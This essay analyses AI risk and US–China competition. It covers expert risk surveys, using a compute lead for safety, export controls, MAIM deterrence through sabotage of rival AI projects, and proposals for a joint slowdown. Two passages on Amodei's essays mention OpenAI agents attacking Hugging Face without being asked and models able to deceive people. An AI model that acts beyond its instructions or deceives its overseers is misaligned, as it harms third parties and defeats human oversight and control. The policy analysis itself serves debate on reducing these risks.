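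One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. They gave higher figures for dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent) and the centralisation of power (18 per cent), though the margins of error overlap heavily. They estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce the chance for competitive dynamics to 7 per cent, one of the largest drops in the study. But when the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

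Competition's place in the ranking is hard to interpret because it does most of its harm through the other risks. If a company rushes out a model that helps somebody build a weapon, an expert could count the deaths under competition, dangerous capabilities or weapons. The definition also covers rivalry between companies, so the 16.6 per cent is not an estimate for rivalry between states alone.

None of these surveys can supply the missing numbers in the worked example either. Diplomats and donors need to know the risk with a war and the risk without one, but the published figures are totals. The surveys also measure very different events. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments defined an AI catastrophe as something like 800 million deaths, a much higher threshold than a $100 billion loss, and put its probability at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

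The choice of experts also matters. The Delphi panellists worked on AI risk and rated their own subfields, and 79 per cent of them were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than their peers and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. Superforecasters have a better record, but only on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

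The surveys provide very little evidence about tractability, which decided the ranking in the example. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which remedies would work. The drop from 16.6 to 7 per cent is weak evidence of tractability, because each expert imagined a different set of precautions and a risk that starts high has further to fall. Most of those precautions may have had nothing to do with relations between states.

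### Objections and replies

Some effects of rivalry may reduce risk. Large nuclear arsenals, for instance, may make wars between great powers rarer while making any that do occur far worse. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) have a similar disagreement about AI. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when rivals can easily misjudge each other, so faster development could make things more stable. Miles Brundage expects haste to lead to corner-cutting and disaster. Falling behind also does not always make a state reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical study of risky technology races, a lagging state that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches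 up.

Founders Pledge replies that, for most of the effects it examined, more intense competition still looks likely to raise the risk. That is a judgement about the average effect, but a funder can choose specific projects. A hotline that helps two governments identify a false alarm has a clear enough benefit whether or not Kreps is right. The benefit of a campaign to shrink one side's arsenal, or to slow its AI companies, is much less certain.

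Military competition can also lead governments to fund protection against other risks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded early work on mRNA vaccines years before Covid-19, and the American satellites that detect missile launches also record asteroids exploding in the atmosphere. A more peaceful world might have spent less on both. Estimates should already account for this benefit, so the 10 per cent in the example should be the risk that remains after including any protection funded because of war or rivalry. Military sponsors also have reasons to keep such work secret, and a secret vaccine programme is especially likely to alarm a rival.

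The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can do little about relations between great powers. Dafoe (2022) writes that great-power security competition can produce existential risks and is also among the hardest dynamics to govern. Clare estimates very roughly that 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities already work on the most relevant parts of foreign policy, compared with an older estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. Those working on foreign policy disagree about what to do, and scholars of international relations still dispute when deterrence works and whether trade makes states more peaceful.

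Defenders of the view reply that the field is crowded in general but has gaps. Few people understand both American policy towards China and the dangers of advanced AI, and Clare thinks people with such combinations of knowledge are badly needed. The earlier *Great power conflict report*, also from the donor advisers Founders Pledge, holds that philanthropists can at least nudge events towards peace. Founders Pledge has since coordinated a $300,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for work on the dangers of AI competition between the United States and China, including unofficial dialogues. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) presents "defusing great power competition" as a strategy already in action.

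These grants prove that there is work to fund, but not that the work succeeds. Suppose that the Carnegie grant lowered the chance of a hot or cold war from 30 to 29.99 per cent. In the worked example, that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by six in a million, which would be excellent value for $300,000, but no evaluation could detect the change. A donor who wants evidence of success would do better to choose work that is worthwhile on both views, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons or improving the security of pathogen laboratories. Such work is useful whether or not the great powers become friendlier, and more useful if they do not.

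## Keeping a lead over rivals and spending it on safety

Some strategists assume that rivalry between the great powers will continue and expect somebody to build superintelligence whatever any one country decides, so they want a responsible state to build it first. With a comfortable lead, that state could slow down at the most dangerous point, when AI systems start doing most of the work of building their successors, and still finish before a less careful rival. If the two were evenly matched, slowing down would risk letting the rival finish first.

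Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that a lead of "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. Once AI does the research, whoever has the better AI also improves it faster, so a small gap grows. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use its lead for diplomacy. Once it was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on who else could build such systems. He wanted the United States to make this offer before a desperate rival tried sabotage.

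Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hoped in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies could turn superiority in AI into an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2026 he was more worried about speed. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He still rejects a complete halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

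### A lead for safety or for dominance

The American government also wants a lead, but it has not promised to use it for safety. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race to be won, and Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". In September 2026, while Amodei was calling for a slower pace, President Trump said that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that Trump argued the country had to keep that lead.

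Someone who wants a lead for safety should be willing to give up some of it at the right moment, while someone who wants dominance has no reason to. Amodei and Aschenbrenner partly hold both positions, since they also want democracies to stay ahead afterwards. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how, around 2021 and 2022, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed to a concern about China, and policymakers came to favour both speeding up American progress and slowing China's.

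Until it is time to slow down, the two positions recommend much the same things: more chips at home, fewer for China, and better protection against spies. A rival therefore has little evidence of which one it faces. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. This is Jervis's security dilemma, which a sincere plan to slow down later does little to ease now.

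### How much time the lead could buy

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main estimates of the US lead over China in AI as of late 2026. The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so the article suggests adding about two months to that estimate.

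If the rival keeps up its pace, a leader seven months ahead can delay building a dangerous system by at most seven months before the rival builds one. The limit is the same whether the leader stops completely for seven months or spreads the delay over two years. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" spent on safety would greatly reduce the risk, but a seven-month lead is too short for even one extra year.

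But China's pace depends partly on America's. Chinese companies learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies stopped producing anything new to learn from, China would probably need between 7 and 14 months to catch up. A one-year delay might then be possible, but a two-year delay would require China to slow down as well.

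If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a seven-month lead might become an enormous difference in capability, as Aschenbrenner expected. That would make the lead more valuable in war, but safety researchers would still have only seven months. AI could help with the safety research too, though nobody knows how much of that work it could do reliably.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that even two years would be far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and he would then use the lead to go as slowly as possible without losing. How useful a lead is depends heavily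 on whether Lifland or Amodei is right about how long safety takes, and neither can yet point to a method that makes superintelligence safe.

### Spending computing power instead of time

A leader can also spend its advantage in computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that this alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

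Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so halving the American total costs less than half the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth about 3.25 months:

lead before copying ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power).

The table applies this rule to American companies that move part of their computing power from advancing capabilities to safety. It is a rough illustration, because nobody knows whether copying would keep recovering half of the lead or a fixed 6.5 months.

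| Share still used to advance capabilities | Ratio to China | Lead before copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

Moving half of the computing power to safety would use up about two or three months of the actual lead, and moving three-quarters might use up all of it. Shifting computing power this way would greatly expand safety research but delay more capable models by only a few months. Researchers who need to run more experiments would benefit more than those who need time to think.

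Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic. He puts the national American advantage in computing power at about 9 to 1, and the advantage of one leading American company over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the 3.5 to 1 advantage makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two companies' models are equally capable. The American company could match its counterpart's speed with about 29 per cent of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack also considers the objection that this calculation is less reassuring if China pools its computing power in one project and American companies do not.

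### What export controls do to the gap

The American advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls, which the United States first imposed on advanced AI chips in 2022. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China therefore cannot easily replace the chips it is unable to import.

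Amodei fears a race but supports export controls because, as he told ChinaTalk, he worries about a race between equally matched countries. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models at lower cost, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made the controls more important. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the chip shortage has also pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip. ChinaTalk doubts that this closes much of the gap, since American companies can adopt the same improvements and have more computing power to find their own.

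US policy has not consistently protected the US lead. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the conditions set in January 2026: independent testing, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say he pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

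By 11 May 2026 his bureau had approved the transfer of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Approval did not guarantee a sale, however. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending on 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter. China's government was restricting imports to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips, which partly had the same effect as the American controls.

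In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped the licensed shipments, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. The day before, the administration had moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies remote access. The 16-to-1 estimate already includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so cutting off that access would widen the gap.

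As a rough estimate from the doubling rule, if imports raised Chinese companies' computing power by 50 per cent, the lead before copying would shrink by about two months. That would be a large loss for a country hoping to use a seven-month lead for safety.

### Who decides, and what fills the time

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its American competitors long before it falls behind China. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, but he acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In November he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under such a law, Congress and regulators would decide when to give up some of the lead for safety, though a president who opposes slowing down might make that difficult.

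Somebody also has to check that companies have slowed down. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has started working with some such evaluators. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal.

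Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work he has in mind: aligning models with human values, studying how they work internally, testing them for longer, and running the laboratories more carefully. A leader may have no dangerous behaviour to study if it slows down too early, but it may be unable to correct that behaviour if it waits too long.

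### Would the leader really slow down?

Critics doubt that anyone who has fought for a lead would give it up. The same computing power that could test a model can train a better one, which brings in customers and money for more chips. A company can always find a reason to wait another month before spending its lead on safety, and companies have already dropped safety pledges under competitive pressure. Seeking a lead can also speed up the race. Amodei concedes this, but thinks the leading company has the most influence over its competitors' safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as copy its precautions, and that a company in second place can also set an example.

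Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much it would have gained otherwise. Parrack's reply relies less on goodwill. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to accidents that led to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time or even be faster overall. This is a good argument for precautions against ordinary failures. It is a much weaker argument for a long delay over a danger that has not yet caused an accident, and the case for keeping a lead depends on that kind of delay. A binding limit, agreed before anyone knows which company will benefit, would be more credible than a promise to stop later.

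### Theft and copying

Copying shortens the lead gradually, but theft could end it at once, because a spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself. Theft would be worst during a slowdown, when the thief could carry on from the same point while the leader held back. Parrack warns that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need government help.

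Distillation is already widespread. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Alibaba had collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Customers who use a model to write software still need to see its code and actions, and Chinese companies can learn from those. Copying is therefore hardest to prevent in software, the skill most useful for building better AI.

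One reply is to spend part of the lead on security first, since a slower pace gives companies time to protect their weights. Another is to delay the public release of new models. If copying saves Chinese companies six months and American companies hold models back for six months longer, Chinese companies have to wait longer to copy them, and the true gap might widen. But delaying release only helps against misuse by customers and copying by competitors. If a company continues to build more capable models in private, it gains no extra time to prevent loss of control.

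Parrack adds that a thief with a ninth of the computing power can run far fewer copies of a stolen model. The owner may therefore keep an economic or military advantage after a theft, but this does little for safety if even a few copies could cause a catastrophe.

### Power within the leading state

People who argue for keeping a lead assume that the winner will remain responsible after it wins. Amadori and colleagues question whether a state that won the race could keep its own politics stable. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. A president, a general or a company's executives with sole control of superintelligence might no longer need them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the two main risks of advanced AI are loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company.

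Defenders of keeping a lead can answer that a rival dictatorship with the same technology would be worse, and that democracies have courts, elections and several competing AI companies. Those protections work only if they apply to the most powerful systems. Embedded evaluators could report unauthorised use, and a government could require approval from several independent bodies before anyone used such a system for policing or war. Keeping several companies near the front would also make it harder for one group to take control, but each company would have less room to slow down alone.

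The safest way to protect a model from foreign spies is to give very few people access to it and tell the public little about it, but this secrecy also helps anyone planning to misuse it at home. A single secret government project would be easier to slow down and guard than several companies, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice if its leaders turned the system against their own country. Legislators would need to give courts and independent inspectors access before the project had a decisive lead, because afterwards its leaders might be able to refuse.

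## Deterring rivals by threatening their AI projects

A government that expects a rival's lead in AI to become permanent has a reason to attack while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to promote stability. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. If the United States and China each knew that the other could wreck a reckless project, neither would have much reason to start one.

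### From spying to strikes

A state practising MAIM begins by spying on its rival's AI projects. If one seems to threaten its survival, the state responds with increasingly severe attacks. It first covertly sabotages the model's training, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild attacks gives the rival a chance to back down, and a mild attack may be enough.

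Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state would want to stop such a project whether or not its rival could control the result. The rival might dominate everyone else if it kept control of a superintelligence, and might get everyone killed if it didn't. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

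They believe that MAIM already describes the world, since both powers have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, that most laboratories have weak security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber forces already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

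*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends MAIM as a policy, which is a separate claim from saying that it already exists. Without such a policy, frightened governments might sabotage each other at random. The paper proposes that rivals discuss which projects would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

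The strategy's two other parts are non-proliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. These goals partly conflict with MAIM. Securing a laboratory against theft by terrorists also makes it harder for a foreign government to monitor, and vigorous competition can look like a bid for dominance. Hendrycks supports competition short of a crash programme, and his post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* calls an American "AI Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence ill-advised.

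The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could retaliate. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that such comparisons can be useful even where the two technologies differ. The main difference here is that a country relying on MAIM has to attack first, based on a prediction about what its rival's project will become, while a country with a secure second strike can wait until it is attacked.

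*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the usual requirements of deterrence to the idea. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing a line that the other side can see and explain. The threatened attack must be possible, the rival must believe it would come, and the harm it would do to the rival must outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line.

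### Detecting a bid for dominance

The most advanced AI currently depends on very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or conceal it underground. A foreign government that can see a data centre still learns little about what the models inside it can do. Abecassis adds that developers themselves cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and that they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and better tools.

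A hypothetical example shows how accurate a government's intelligence would have to be. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of starting a bid for dominance in any given year. Spies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but they raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Real and false alarms would then be equally common, each with a 9 per cent chance per year. If the government attacked after every alarm, half of its attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. It might risk a covert cyberattack on those odds, but it would need much better evidence for a missile strike. The escalation ladder helps with this problem, although its mildest steps are also the least likely to stop a project.

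Inspections could provide better evidence, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests demanding them under threat of sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and expect the fear of sabotage to make governments more willing to accept inspections later. They add that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to notice. Their answer is reasonable while laboratories remain easy to spy on, but it will become weaker if laboratories improve their security, as the non-proliferation part of the strategy requires.

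### Drawing a line

Hendrycks's example of a forbidden act is running thousands of AIs that do AI research entirely on their own. Critics reply that a country could approach this point in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers already use AI to help build its successors, and the shift to full automation may not happen on any particular day.

Abecassis thinks this line also comes too late, since a recursion might finish before anyone could identify it and respond. He would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but forbidding them would block advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. MAIM would then be close to an enforced halt. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that good monitoring could support earlier lines.

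They argue, however, that a line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the victim of a blackout notices it at once and the only doubt is how severe the response will be, whereas two governments may disagree about whether an AI project has done anything forbidden.

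Hendrycks and Khoja would reduce the doubt through continuing talks and, if those failed, through early sabotage to show the rival it had gone too far. They also argue that MAIM works even when nobody can tell who was responsible for an attack. Anonymous sabotage could discourage investment in a project, but it is a poor way to tell a rival what it must not do. Training runs sometimes fail by accident, so a company might fix what it took to be a fault and carry on.

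In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that there will be a decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with many discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. If he is right, countries could not draw a clear line, but they would also have less need for one, because no single advance would give one country control over the rest. He acknowledges that leaders who believed otherwise might still attack.

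### What sabotage could achieve

In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects smaller attacks to cause delays. Developers can return to the last good version of a model if a training run goes wrong, and they can switch off the power when an attack on their hardware begins. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly. In the games he had seen, even military strikes had not stopped AI development, though he notes that the sample is small.

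The table illustrates how slower progress would affect a race. It uses Epoch's estimate of a seven-month American lead, but the other numbers are invented. It also assumes that China's progress does not depend on copying American models.

| Situation | American project finishes after | Chinese project finishes after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
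| China slows the American project by a quarter | 32 months | 31 months | None (China is 1 month ahead) |
| Each country slows the other by a quarter | 32 months | 41 months | 9 months |

One-sided sabotage could reverse the lead, but the United States would probably retaliate. If the retaliation did equal damage, superintelligence would arrive eight months later and the same country would still be ahead. Safety researchers might welcome the delay, but they might get little use from it if the companies under attack spent the time on repairs and security.

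Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be worthwhile even if a rival decides to race regardless. They argue that the threat would make the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, less attractive than safer ones. Protecting a project would also divert money from research, and a rival that kept fortifying its data centres while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions. Pushing rivals towards safer methods would directly reduce the risk of losing control, but it depends on the attacker being able to tell a safer project from a more dangerous one, which again raises the difficulty of detection.

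### Whether a rival would believe the threat

A threatened country can also threaten retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous still. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could try to strengthen this preference by threatening massive retaliation and by hardening and hiding its projects. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

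Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They regard sabotaging a rival's bid for total dominance as self-defence against aggression. They add that any race to superintelligence risks escalation, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

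A policy of attacking early can make the danger worse. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also saw that a country that reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to prevent it. That possibility would encourage countries to rush and hide their work in the final stage of development, when caution matters most.

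### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts are good evidence that a powerful state will sabotage or bomb a programme it fears, even before the programme has produced a weapon. But unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Abecassis draws a less encouraging lesson from Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The worm probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, even though they were similar machines in a single programme. AI computing power is spread across different kinds of hardware run by several organisations, so an attack on it would probably do proportionately less damage before someone intervened.

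The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a closer match, because both sides had nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case in which the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over a change in the balance of power. They find it hard to imagine a government taking the same risk to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The missiles in Cuba were recognisable as weapons in aerial photographs and were outside Soviet territory, yet President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The crisis shows that a nuclear power may accept a serious risk of war, but it is weak evidence that one would bomb another's homeland.

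*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether the race could lead a state to go to war, either to secure the advantages of advanced AI or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for anyone who briefs governments, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it but also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it.

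That belief does not seem widespread among Chinese officials. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden strategic defeat. The United States and China may therefore have the means to carry out MAIM but not the fear that would lead them to do so. The claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM already describes the world is at best half true.

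### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own territory. China could therefore disrupt American AI without attacking American territory, because a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could halt the delivery of new chips. China might consider this less dangerous than a missile attack on a data centre in Texas.

A chip cutoff would be slow and imprecise. Data centres that already have their chips could keep running, so a cutoff would do little against a project months from completion and would probably come too late to counter a sudden intelligence recursion. It makes more sense as a way to hold back a rival over several years. It would also hurt the many other industries that rely on Taiwanese chips, as well as Chinese companies that import Nvidia processors made in Taiwan.

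The greater danger may be that each government misreads the other's motive. The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan. If it depended on Taiwanese chips for a lead in AI, it would have another reason to intervene, and it might treat a dispute about Taiwan's status as an attempt to cripple its AI projects. China might see American military support for the island as a way to protect an American bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

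### Making restraint worthwhile

A state will give up a project only if it expects to be better off than if it continued. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that MAIM may not meet this condition, because a country loses its AI programme whether it stops or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, that having its project wrecked leaves it with 20, and that restraint is worth R. If q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, restraint is the better choice when

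R > 100(1 − q) + 20q, or q > (100 − R) ÷ 80.

If restraint is worth 60, because the government can keep useful AI and trusts its rival to hold back too, sabotage must have a better than 50 per cent chance of success to give the government a reason to stop. If the government expects the rival to cheat and restraint is worth only 30, the required chance rises to 87.5 per cent. If restraint is worth 20, the same as a wrecked project, even certain sabotage gives the government no reason to stop.

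Harsher punishment can make up for small rewards for restraint. If attacks on other targets reduced the value of a failed project from 20 to minus 60, a government that valued restraint at only 20 would stop once sabotage had more than a 50 per cent chance of success. But this means threatening a much wider war. Reassurance is safer, and it helped end the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union removed its missiles after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

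Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards similar bargains, since wary rivals will not accept limits that nobody can enforce. Abecassis suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that neither would fully trust such a promise, so he would back it with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. This means dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening cyber defences, and preparing society to keep working through disruption.

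*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient, an idea inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Like a secure second-strike capability, an AI project that can survive sabotage should give its owner less reason to panic.

This is almost the opposite of Hendrycks's advice, because MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Which advice is better depends on what the protected project could do. A missile submarine can punish an attacker but cannot give its owner control of the world, so protecting it makes both sides safer. A data centre might produce a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival that could not stop it once it was protected would have a stronger reason to attack before the protection was finished. Resilience is therefore the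 safer policy if Mazarr is right that AI will advance gradually. If a sudden leap is possible, governments would need to give rivals a way to check what happens inside a data centre before making it hard to attack.

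## Slowing down or stopping together

Supporters of MAIM would stop a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it. Other researchers would rather have the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence yet. They don't expect either government to put humanity ahead of its own security, but they think a race would be bad even for the country that won it.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

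For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the two beliefs that make racing attractive: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A well-informed rival would then have reason to attack the project, as supporters of MAIM argue.

The leader would escape this danger if the rival had not noticed what superintelligence meant, but then there would be nobody to race against. The leader could try to work in secret, but so large a project would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security could stop the rival's spies from stealing the research and erasing the leader's lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

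Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should also expect a greater risk of losing control, though they take no position on how likely this is. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Gradual progress would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability. Methods that controlled one system might then fail on a much stronger one a few months later, with little time to invent replacements.

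Someone who expects gradual progress, as Mazarr does, can reject this argument but has less reason to race in the first place.

Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States might lose the race. At most one country can win, so a government that provokes a reluctant rival into racing makes its own defeat more likely. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both countries might enter a crisis believing that they were ahead.

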